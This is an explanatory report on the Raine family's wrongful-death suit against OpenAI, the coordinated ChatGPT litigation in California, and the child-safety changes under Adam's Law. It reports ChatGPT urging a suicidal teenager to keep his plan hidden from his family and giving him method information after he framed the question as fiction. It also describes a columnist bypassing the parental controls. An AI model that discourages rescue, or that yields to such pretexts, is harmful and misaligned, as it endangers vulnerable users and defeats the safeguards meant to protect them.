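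An alert to Adam's parents would have been the measure most likely to save him. A 1978 study by Richard Seiden, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, followed 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves at one San Francisco location. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Someone had physically intervened in those cases, which an alert doesn't guarantee, but Adam lived with both parents, and they say they would have acted. The legal difficulty is *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), in which parents sued a psychiatrist who had not told them that their daughter was suicidal. As Lucas recounted in *Nally*, the Court of Appeal declined to require psychiatrists to reveal such confidences about outpatients. OpenAI can argue that a software company should not have a heavier duty than a psychiatrist.

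The exchange of 27 March, when ChatGPT asked Adam not to leave out something he wanted his family to find, avoids much of this trouble. The parents need only claim that ChatGPT should not have talked him out of a plan to be rescued, not that OpenAI should have rescued him. They also don't have to guess what he wanted, because he told ChatGPT. If he had left it out and someone had found it, his parents would probably have learned of the danger fifteen days before he died.

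Adam might have changed his mind anyway. And if witnesses confirm OpenAI's claim that people ignored his cries for help, one more signal might also have gone unnoticed. Still, of all the counterfactuals, this one seems to give the parents the best chance of meeting the "more likely than not" standard.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts give OpenAI only limited help. He said he had had them for about five years, and most people who have such thoughts never die by suicide. The long history makes his death less surprising, but it doesn't explain why he died in April 2025. ChatGPT may have made the difference, as may his illness, his move to studying at home or the loss of daily contact with friends. On 10 March he told ChatGPT that fear of the afterlife and "a little hope" held him back, so he still had reasons not to kill himself that another person might have strengthened.

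### What the research shows

Researchers have studied chatbots' effects on loneliness and dependence more than their effects on suicide. In the largest early trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. The trial also didn't include minors.

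Some chatbot users do seem to benefit. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Half used it for four weeks while the other half waited for access. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, more than in those who waited. Staff watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. Adam had no such supervision, so the trial is better evidence of what a safer design could do than of GPT-4o's safety.

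Surveys also report benefits, though it's less certain that the chatbots caused them. When Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from acting on or having suicidal thoughts. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 by Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, about 13% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those said it had helped. Neither survey could include anyone who had died, and people aren't always good judges of what helped them.

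The clinical evidence of harm is more limited but closer to this case. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark (2026) searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found a few dozen patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions and in some cases by worsening suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases. It also had no comparison group, and sicker patients may turn to chatbots more. Studies like this establish that such harm is plausible and worth testing for, but they don't measure how often it happens.

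### What OpenAI's 0.15% does and doesn't mean

People on both sides of the debate cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, because suicidal thoughts are common. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any service with 800 million users will include many people in crisis, even if it harms none of them and prevents some suicides.

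To learn whether ChatGPT makes suicidal thoughts worse, researchers would have to follow similar people who use it to different degrees, or not at all, and compare how their thoughts change. A weekly count can't show whether a user was suicidal before the first chat or better after the last one. It also misses anyone who hides the intention, and depends on how well OpenAI's software recognises the signs. The count is more relevant to foreseeability than to causation. It shows that OpenAI could measure the problem once it looked, although the company published it six months after Adam died.

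### What an expert could tell a jury

Jurors can often decide causation from common sense, but the Judicial Council notes that they need expert testimony when the issue is beyond common experience. The effect of months of chatbot conversations on a depressed teenager is probably such an issue. Judge Loren Freestone (2024) wrote in *Tentative Ruling*, a San Diego decision about another death, that an expert must explain how the facts support the conclusion that negligence caused a death, not merely state it.

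Statistics could help only if better studies existed, because none of the studies above measured deaths. If heavy chatbot use multiplied the risk of suicide by *R*, and heavy users were otherwise the same as other people, the share of their suicides due to that use would be (*R* − 1)/*R*. A 50% increase in risk gives one third, a doubling one half, and a tripling two thirds. A plaintiff relying only on such figures would need to show that the risk more than doubled. Evidence about one person can move the probability that chatbot use caused their death well above or below the average.

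An expert could carry out a psychological autopsy of Adam, using interviews with relatives and friends, his medical and school records, his browsing history and the full chats. That could establish when he got worse, how ill he was before September 2024, and which events came just before each attempt. A clinician could say how suicidal teenagers tend to react to encouragement, secrecy or an offer of help. Engineers could run his messages through GPT-4o with a feature switched off and show how the replies change. But no expert could observe how Adam would have reacted to those different replies.

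Experts would almost certainly disagree about causation. In *Green*, one testified that proper care would have prevented the suicide, and another that nobody can predict suicide with any accuracy. Research supports the second expert. Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. But predicting a suicide is harder than judging afterwards whether a particular influence contributed to it. The jury in *Green* heard both experts and still found the centre's negligence a substantial factor. The Raines don't have to prove causation with certainty. A California court, in a passage the Judicial Council quotes, accepted that causation is "incapable of mathematical proof" and that jurors may rely on ordinary human experience.

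## What has happened in court so far?

No jury has heard expert testimony on Adam's death, and no trial date has been publicly reported. The biggest step so far was a procedural one in early 2026, when a judge grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted this, and the Raines opposed it. The group has since grown from 12 suits to a reported 33, and no ruling has been reported on whether any of their claims can go to a jury.

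| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue in San Francisco |
| 22 October 2025 | They file the amended complaint |
| 6 November 2025 | Other plaintiffs file seven suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco |
| 14 November 2025 | Those plaintiffs petition to coordinate all eight cases |
| 25 November 2025 | OpenAI files its answer to the Raines |
| 30 January 2026 | Judge Stephen Murphy hears the petition and grants it |
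| 3 February 2026 | Murphy signs the written order, which lists 12 cases and pauses them |
| March 2026 | Mealey's reports that the state's Judicial Council has coordinated a first 10 |
| 24 July 2026 | A San Francisco judge begins planning the litigation |
| 1 December 2026 | The group reportedly stands at 33, before Judge Ethan Schulman |

### How the Raines' suit became one of eight

For ten weeks the Raines' suit was the only one of its kind against OpenAI. Then the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm founded to sue over social media's effects on young people, and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more on a single day. Four concerned suicides, including that of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The plaintiffs in the other three were alive and blamed ChatGPT for delusions. Batt and Dinçer of the Tech Justice Law Project wrote in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) that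 the seven suits raised the possibility of a mass tort action, in which many people sue over harm from the same product.

Eight days later the seven sets of plaintiffs asked the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to put their cases and the Raines' before one judge. The Raines had not joined the request. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped prepare and file their original complaint, but by 14 November it no longer represented them, and Edelson PC was their only law firm. The petitioners' memorandum doesn't explain why. The family's former lawyers were now trying to have the Raines' case grouped with the others, while Edelson wanted to keep it separate.

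### What coordination joins and what stays separate

California lets one judge take over civil suits from different counties if they share an important question of fact or law. The judge deciding whether to coordinate the suits also considers the convenience of witnesses, how far each case has advanced, the risk of contradictory rulings and the chances of settlement. Each family in a coordinated proceeding keeps its own suit, evidence and claim for damages, and can decide for itself whether to settle. Press reports often call this a consolidation or confuse it with a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone else.

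The cases overlap mostly in the work before trial. The petitioners expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to go through terabytes of electronic records. Without coordination, an engineer who worked on GPT-4o could have to testify about the same launch eight times. Two judges could also disagree on whether ChatGPT is a product. The Volokh Conspiracy, which published the memorandum, warned readers that it was "a partisan presentation", but coordination would still reduce repeated work.

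The petitioners relied mainly on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), which concerned some 600 suits over breast implants. A trial judge had refused to coordinate them because they involved different manufacturers, designs and injuries. The Court of Appeal disagreed because lawyers could still prepare the cases more efficiently together. By that standard, eight suits against one company over one chatbot were easy to group. The court also held that coordinated cases need not go to trial together, and that the judge in charge can separate a truly unusual case.

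The eight cases differ more than the memorandum suggests. According to the memorandum, they involved "the same version" of ChatGPT and harms that arose in or after April 2025. But OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly, and Adam died two weeks before the company released the overly flattering update it later withdrew. A document about that update could be central to another family's case but of little use to the Raines. The cause of each death or breakdown is also a separate question, which in Adam's case depends on his history, his family and his messages.

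The petitioners also wrongly stated that nobody had begun discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, in any of the eight cases. OpenAI had sent the Raines its request for memorial records two months earlier. The petitioners correctly said that OpenAI had not yet answered any of the complaints, but it answered the Raines' eleven days later. So by the January hearing, the Raines' suit was further along than the petitioners had suggested in their memorandum.

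### Who wanted it, and who did not

The Judicial Council assigned a judge in December to consider the petition, according to Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026). The judge was Stephen Murphy of San Francisco. According to his order for San Francisco Superior Court, OpenAI and Altman filed a brief in support, and Matthew Raine and First County Bank filed an opposition.

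First County Bank is the executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank's suit alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Edelson PC represents the bank, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so the two objecting plaintiffs had the same law firm. This is consistent with Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), which reports objections from a single plaintiffs' lawyer.

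Murphy's order doesn't give the reasons for the opposition, and no public account of them has emerged. The most likely reason is delay. The Raines had sued first, amended their complaint and received an answer, and in a group they would have to wait for plaintiffs who had only just filed. Control is another possible reason. In coordinated litigation a few lawyers usually speak for all the plaintiffs on shared questions, and Edelson PC, with two of the twelve cases, could not count on being among them. The firm may also have thought that its evidence would be more persuasive alone. The Raines' claim that ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old practical help with suicide is simpler than a claim that it made an adult delusional, and a judge considering both at once might write a more cautious ruling.

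With the cases grouped, OpenAI can argue each legal point, produce its documents and have its executives questioned just once. A slower timetable also generally suits a defendant. But a single bad ruling could affect every case, and families who could not afford to fight the company alone can share experts and evidence. The petitioners also argued that settlements in mass torts almost always follow some kind of grouping. That may appeal to OpenAI too, since a defendant usually wants a settlement that ends as many claims as possible.

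Murphy sided with the petitioners and OpenAI, finding that the cases were complex and suitable for coordination. His written order did not discuss the objections. He recommended San Francisco, where the Raines had filed, as the site and named the First District of the Court of Appeal to review decisions in the coordinated cases. That court would hear any appeal in these cases over whether ChatGPT is a product.

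### The pause

The order halted all twelve cases until the Judicial Council assigned a trial judge, with one exception. If the two sides had already begun to exchange evidence and disagreed about whether a response was complete, they still had to negotiate in good faith. But neither could ask a judge to settle the disagreement, and neither could continue challenging the other's pleadings.

The pause probably hurt the Raines more than most of the other plaintiffs, because they had more under way. If OpenAI held back its 2024 test results, for example, the family's lawyers could complain but could not get an order forcing the company to produce them. The pause did help the family in one way, because OpenAI could not ask a judge to make them hand over videos and eulogies from Adam's memorial.

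OpenAI had also moved to pause the case, but Murphy cancelled the 19 February hearing on its motion because his order had made the motion unnecessary. Under his order, the pause ended when the Judicial Council assigned the trial judge, although a judge who takes over a large group of cases can delay some of the work while planning the rest. It is hard to say how many months the Raines lost, because there is no public report of a trial date before coordination or of the day Schulman took over.

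### The case that stayed outside

A federal suit over the same Connecticut deaths is not part of the group. Soelberg's estate, represented by Emily Lyons and a different law firm, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025. Lyons's suit concerns his suicide, while First County Bank's suit in state court concerns the killing of his mother. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Lyons case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court, in exceptional circumstances, defer to a state court that is handling much the same dispute.

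Seeborg refused to halt the federal wrongful-death suit on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one, and wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting he had to defer. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, so the ruling does not directly help the Raines on the merits.

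The Raines could still use part of Seeborg's reasoning if Schulman tried to decide all the failure-to-warn claims together. Seeborg thought that such a claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI might have known different things about self-harm and about violence towards others. This argument would not have kept the Raines out of the group, because Murphy needed only enough common ground to make shared preparation worthwhile, whereas Seeborg had to be confident that the state case would resolve the federal one before he could stand aside.

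On 29 April 2026, Edelson PC filed seven other cases against OpenAI in federal court for families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Edelson PC, 2026, firm website). The firm may have wanted to keep them out of the state proceeding, but foreign plaintiffs can often sue in federal court, so the choice isn't evidence of why it opposed coordination for the Raines. According to the same page, the Adams suit was the first wrongful death case over a chatbot to name Microsoft, which explains why some reports describe the coordinated litigation as being against both companies.

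### Why the counts differ

The petition covered eight cases. Before Murphy heard it on 30 January, lawyers gave notice of four more they wanted to add, bringing the total in his order to twelve. They gave notice of First County Bank's case on 2 January, two others on 26 January and the fourth on 29 January.

Daily Journal reported 13 cases after the hearing. The extra case is probably *Knowlton v. OpenAI*, which was on a list the petitioners emailed to the court. Murphy explained in a footnote that he had no evidence of proper notice in that case, so he left it out and said the lawyers could raise it with the trial judge. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 cases but calls them all wrongful death suits, although at least three of the plaintiffs were suing over their own injuries.

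The figure of 10 comes from the next stage, when the Judicial Council agreed to coordinate "an initial batch of 10 actions", as Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported on 12 March. It is unclear why this is two fewer than Murphy's 12. Ten of Murphy's cases came from Los Angeles and San Francisco, and the council might have left the other two for later. However, those two began in Alameda and San Diego, which *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) also lists among the counties involved. The difference doesn't seem to affect the Raines, whose suit was in both the original petition and Murphy's order.

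Most of the later growth came from new suits. At the hearing on 24 July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four more, all filed in San Francisco and likely to join. (The state attorneys general who sued that week did so in their own states' courts.) The count of 33 on 1 December comes from The San Francisco Focal, a weak source, but it is consistent with the earlier figures. For a new case to join, its lawyers must give notice, other parties can object, and the judge decides whether it belongs.

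The newest cases are also less like the Raines'. One of the four from October concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers blame philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over about three months, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model and announced new protections for teenagers. If Mathias used a later model, his family's lawyers will need records that have no bearing on Adam's death, and collecting them could delay all the cases. A similar failure in a later model would help the Raines by making it harder for OpenAI to present Adam's conversations as an isolated event. But it would also suggest that the problem is difficult to fix, which OpenAI could use to argue that no safer design was available in 2025.

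### Before Judge Schulman

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases. At the July hearing, almost six months after Murphy's order, the judge was only beginning "to plot a course forward" in litigation that could last for years, according to Swift's report, which doesn't name the judge in its opening lines. The table lists the usual next steps and what is publicly known about each.

| Step | What it would mean for the Raines | Position in early December 2026 |
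| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead lawyers | A small team speaks for all the plaintiffs on shared questions | Approved, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) |
| Master complaint | One document sets out the common allegations, and each family adds its own facts | None reported |
| Ruling on a demurrer | The judge decides which claims fail in law even if the facts alleged are true | None reported |
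| Discovery orders | The judge sets what each side must hand over, and when | None reported |
| First cases for trial | The judge picks a few cases to go before juries ahead of the rest | None reported, so it is unknown whether the Raines' is one |
| Trial date | The Raines' evidence reaches a jury | None reported |

Routine orders in a group of cases like this often get no press coverage, so some of these steps may have happened without being reported. A ruling on whether the strict liability claims can go ahead would be more likely to get coverage.

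It matters a good deal to the Raines whether Edelson PC is among the lead lawyers, who normally decide which OpenAI employees to question and which documents to press for. Lawyers whose clients mostly suffered delusions might concentrate on ChatGPT's flattery and memory, while the Raines most need the records of how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-4o's replies about suicide. A master complaint raises the same concern, because the Raines' charge that OpenAI deliberately weakened its suicide rules is central to their claim for punitive damages but may matter less to someone who was never suicidal.

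OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint and is not known to have filed a demurrer in their case. It can still attack their claims before trial, because California allows a defendant who has filed an answer to ask for judgment on the pleadings, which raises much the same question as a demurrer. The petitioners expected OpenAI to challenge every case on similar grounds, probably including the First Amendment. Schulman could decide those common questions once, and the result would affect the Raines even if the argument began in another family's case.

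The Raines probably have the most at stake in the choice of which cases are tried first. The verdicts in these bellwether trials don't decide the remaining cases, but they help both sides predict how juries will react and what a settlement might be worth. The Raines' suit could be chosen because it is the oldest and much of its evidence is already public. But judges usually want typical cases, and only two of the original eight involved a minor. OpenAI may well prefer to start with a case about an adult whose chats are less disturbing. If the Raines aren't chosen, they could ask Schulman to use the power described in *McGhan* to let their suit proceed separately, but they would have to persuade him that it is different enough from the others.

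The social media litigation in Los Angeles gives some idea of how long the Raines might wait for a verdict. About 1,600 plaintiffs are suing there in a similar coordinated proceeding. The first to get a verdict, a woman identified as K.G.M., won $6 million in March 2026, two years and eight months after she sued in July 2023. At the same pace, a jury would decide the Raines' case in about April 2028, three years after Adam's death. The comparison is rough, because the Los Angeles judge had many more plaintiffs and several defendant companies, while Schulman faces questions about chatbots that no California appeals court has answered. California generally requires plaintiffs to bring a case to trial within five years of filing it, which gives the Raines until August 2030, plus any time during which a court order stopped the case completely.

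## What changes does the family want, and how many have been made?

Besides money, the Raines want a court to order changes to ChatGPT. They list eight at the end of the amended complaint and add two about training data in an earlier passage on the UCL claim. As of December 2026, OpenAI has made several of the ten changes in part but none in full. California will require more from 1 July 2027 under Senate Bill 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law's official short title is "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine. The table compares the parents' demands with OpenAI's changes and the enacted text, from GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

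| Change the parents want | What OpenAI has done | What Adam's Law will require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify every user's age | Estimates ages, since January 2026 | Determine users' ages, or protect everyone as if they were children |
| Parental consent and controls for all minors | Optional controls, since September 2025 | Strict default settings that only a parent can change |
| End the chat when self-harm or suicide methods come up | Nothing announced | No such rule, but time limits on all chats |
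| Report a minor's suicidal thoughts to parents | Alerts to parents with linked accounts | An alert to a linked parent or a direct route to a helpline |
| Refuse questions about methods in a way nobody can get around | Trains models to refuse, with some failures | Reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm |
| Warn users about psychological dependence | Break reminders and notices that ChatGPT is AI | Similar reminders and notices |
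| Stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures | Safety information in a version for teenagers | A published child safety policy |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Publishes its own test results | Independent audits, with confidential reports |
| Delete models built on minors' chats | Nothing announced | No such rule |
| Keep auditable records of where training data came from | Lets parents opt a teenager out of training | Limits on using and selling children's data |

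OpenAI can argue that the court doesn't need to order it to do things it already does. The parents can reply that a company can undo voluntary changes at any time. The changes may also help the parents prove their case. California doesn't allow later safety improvements as proof of negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) its Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the parents would probably lose their strict liability claims, and with them the ability to use the changes as proof.

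### Age checks

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts users' ages, according to TestingCatalog. The system uses account details and patterns of behaviour, and applies stricter settings to anyone it classifies as under 18. Adults it misclassifies can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has placed these suspected minors, and anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, in a separate version of ChatGPT, which it describes in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

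A system that estimates users' ages would probably have identified Adam as a minor, since he asked about high school geometry and, according to his parents' lawyers, had told ChatGPT he was 16. But his parents want mandatory age verification, and an estimate falls short of that. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that OpenAI admits its automated systems make mistakes.

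Stricter age checks would mostly affect adults. If a tenth of 800 million users were under 18, a system that recognised 95% of them but mistook 5% of adults for minors would correctly place 76 million teenagers in the restricted version, miss 4 million, and restrict 36 million adults. (OpenAI's announcements give no real error rates.) About a third of the people in the teenage version would then be adults, who would each have to send in a selfie or accept the limits. Verifying everyone would remove the need to estimate ages, but it would require proof of age from all 800 million users, including people who use ChatGPT to write about an illness or a marriage and would rather not link their face to those conversations.

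Lawmakers chose a milder approach. Under a separate California statute, operating systems and app stores pass a user's age bracket to each app, and Adam's Law requires chatbot companies to use it. The bracket generally comes from the age entered when someone set up the device. Adults give up little privacy this way, but a child who entered an adult's birth date during setup would be treated as an adult. A company that doesn't want to determine ages can apply the children's protections to all its users.

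### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. To link their accounts, a parent sends an invitation and the teenager has to accept it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off voice mode, image generation, memory and the use of the chats for training. Linking also turns on a filter for graphic, sexual and violent material, and the teenager can't turn it off. However, as Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) points out, the teenager can unlink the accounts, and OpenAI then notifies the parent.

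Matthew Raine was unimpressed by OpenAI's parental controls. In written answers to two senators in October 2025, he said early reviews had found "many of the same" risks for children like Adam (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). He cited Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist who got past the controls within minutes and concluded that parents need companies "to bake safety into their products". OpenAI had already conceded that someone who tries can bypass its guardrails. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which OpenAI had consulted, called the controls "a good starting point".

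For a family like the Raines, the larger problem is that the controls do nothing until a parent sees a reason to use them. Matthew Raine wrote that when Adam started using ChatGPT, "we believed it was simply a homework helper". Few parents would set up supervision for a homework helper, and Adam could have declined the invitation. The same answer suggests his parents knew he used ChatGPT and allowed it, which would weaken OpenAI's argument that he lacked their consent. Raine also called it "offensive" to shift responsibility to parents for a product whose design endangers its users.

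OpenAI partly addressed this criticism in January 2026, when its age-prediction system began applying the stricter content settings without a parent having to act. In the teenage version that followed in August, these protections are not "optional settings that users can turn off", writes O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*. But parental alerts and blocked hours still require linked accounts. Neither the launch post nor the August update gives how many families have linked accounts, so it is hard to tell how many teenagers the alerts cover.

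Adam's Law better addresses the problem of uninformed parents. It limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and switches off notifications. Only a linked parent can change these defaults, so they apply even if a parent does nothing. Adam's chatbot had no such restrictions, and by March 2025 he was averaging 3.7 hours a day, nearly twice the new daily limit. However, the law does not require companies to obtain a parent's consent, and it guarantees parents a way to shut off access completely only for children under 16.

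### Telling the parents

Of the changes OpenAI has made, alerts to parents come closest to what might have saved Adam. If OpenAI's software detects that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, they contact the parent whose account is linked to the teenager's by email, text message and phone notification. The message warns of a safety risk but gives no specifics about the chat, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). Human review of these cases fills part of a gap from August 2025, when OpenAI described such review only for users who threatened others. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026.

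If Adam's account had been linked to a parent's, any of the four suicide attempts he reported should have triggered an alert. The first attempt was twenty days before he died. His last photograph might not have triggered one if the reviewers relied on a classifier like the one that scored it zero.

The new law is less strict on this point than press accounts suggest. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the enacted text, a company that finds a "credible and imminent" threat must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar helpline. A company could therefore comply by providing a call button, without notifying a parent.

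The company must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it "knows" of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on" the child's chats. Adam's messages of 22 March would seem to qualify, but a company could argue that it doesn't know until an employee has read them. "Based on" is also unclear. It could mean that the company learned of the self-harm from the chats, or that the chats led to the self-harm, which would be much harder to establish while a child is in danger. The company must also keep the relevant chats for at least three years, which would help families who, like the Raines, learn of them only afterwards.

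Alerting a parent can damage a teenager's trust if the alarm is false, and can endanger a teenager with a violent parent even if it is accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that it will sometimes send alerts without cause and says this is better than staying silent. Adam's Law allows a company to withhold an alert that would risk serious harm to the child. It also requires that teenagers with linked accounts be told in advance that a parent may hear about signs of danger. That is fair to them, but some will stop confiding in ChatGPT, and they may turn to a service with no safeguards instead of an adult. OpenAI says Adam had used at least one other AI service. The company could study whether teenagers confide less by comparing what they write about distress before and after they learn of the alerts.

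In Adam's case the balance seems clearly to favor an alert, which would have done what he apparently hoped for. By his own account he tried to show his mother the mark on his neck, and he wrote that he wanted his family to find something and stop him.

### Refusing, and ending the conversation

The parents want ChatGPT to refuse questions about suicide methods and to end the chat when the subject comes up. Matthew Raine went further in his answers to the senators, writing that conversations about self-harm "should not take place between minors and ChatGPT, period". OpenAI has not accepted this and still tells its models to keep talking to a user in distress. It has tried to improve the replies instead.

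One of those improvements was to route conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would do this soon, according to *OpenAI adds parental controls and expert guidance to ChatGPT*. The company says these models apply its safety rules more consistently, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports. The routing only works if the software detects the distress, and a reasoning model can have its own weaknesses, as GPT-5.1 Thinking did with images.

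Matthew Raine also wanted Altman to tell Congress whether GPT-4o was safe and, if not, to withdraw it immediately. The model was then still available to minors, according to Edelson PC. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten months after Adam's death and long after newer models had replaced it as the default.

OpenAI has not yet built refusals that nobody can get around. GPT-5.5 Instant still failed about one in eight of the company's hard self-harm cases. Adam's Law calls only for "reasonable measures" against encouraging a child to self-harm and a protocol to reduce the risk of statements that promote it. A factual answer about a method, like the one Adam received after he said he was building a character, might not explicitly encourage self-harm.

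The new time limits will end some of these conversations anyway, whatever their subject. The enacted one-hour limit has no exception for a child in crisis. A company could add one by showing the helpline before the session closes. This would be wise, because one danger critics see in the parents' demand is that a child could lose the chat abruptly at night.

### Warnings, marketing and audits

OpenAI's teenage version reminds users to take breaks and tells them it is an AI. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) adds that it also tells them it has no consciousness or feelings. The rules for under-18s that OpenAI added to the Model Spec in December 2025 now also forbid romantic language and encouraging emotional dependence. These measures address dependence but don't quite warn of it. Parents already know that ChatGPT is an AI,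 but a notice that some teenagers come to rely on it instead of people might have made the Raines look more closely.

OpenAI has expanded its marketing to teenagers and their families, and now promotes a dedicated product with study hours, quizzes and homework help. The parents' demand would allow this if the safety disclosures were good enough. Adam's Law will require companies to publish a plain description of how they protect children, but its advertising rules cover the adverts a child sees inside a chat, not how a company promotes the chatbot itself.

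The parents also want an independent monitor to check OpenAI's compliance every quarter. OpenAI has set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of more than 90 physicians in 30 countries, but both only advise the company. Since August 2026, it has also published tests of how its models handle self-harm and other sensitive subjects with users under 18. The tests are useful, although OpenAI chooses and grades them itself.

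Adam's Law requires companies to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to undergo outside audits. The public will see little of the results. According to the successive summaries collected by CalMatters (2026), an early version included an annual public report, and a later one would have sent every audit to the state's attorney general. In the final version, the attorney general can obtain an audit "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

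### Deleting the models

The family's most drastic demand is that OpenAI delete every model and dataset built with chats from Adam and other minors, if it collected those chats "without appropriate safeguards". Training blends all the chats into the same set of numbers, so reliably removing the influence of minors' chats would usually mean training the model again without them. If those chats went into several generations of models, the order could cover much of what OpenAI sells.

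A court might think that out of proportion, especially without evidence that training on Adam's chats harmed anyone. Deletion before trial could also hurt the parents, because their experts may want to run his messages through GPT-4o to test how a different design would have replied. The accompanying demand for records that let an auditor trace where training data came from is far easier to meet. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account keep a teenager's chats out of training, but its own picture of the settings page shows the use of chats for training switched on. Bernard and Hendrix report that on 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, so another court may reach this issue first.

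### How Adam's Law came about

Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. In his written answers afterwards, he asked Congress to question Altman, require safety testing and penalise companies that endanger children. The family had set up a foundation to teach teenagers and parents about the dangers of AI, according to CBS News. Their advocacy has had the most effect in California.

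That autumn the state legislature passed two bills on "companion chatbots", and the Raines campaigned for the stricter one, AB 1064. "We believe AB 1064 will help save young lives in our state," they wrote to Newsom, in a letter quoted in Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety*. The bill would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to minors unless they could ensure the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, Newsday reports. If the quoted chats are accurate, OpenAI could not have offered GPT-4o to Adam under the bill.

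Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products, according to Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. Industry groups had argued that it would take away useful tools such as AI tutors. The objection has some merit, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never write a given thing.

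On 13 October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the weaker bill, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Users known to be minors get a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine, according to TechInformed, and people who can show that a breach injured them can sue. The law would have changed little for Adam, because ChatGPT already referred him to help many times, and even at his level of use he would rarely have seen more than one reminder a day. His parents' best argument under SB 243 would have been that OpenAI's protocol failed to prevent the harmful replies.

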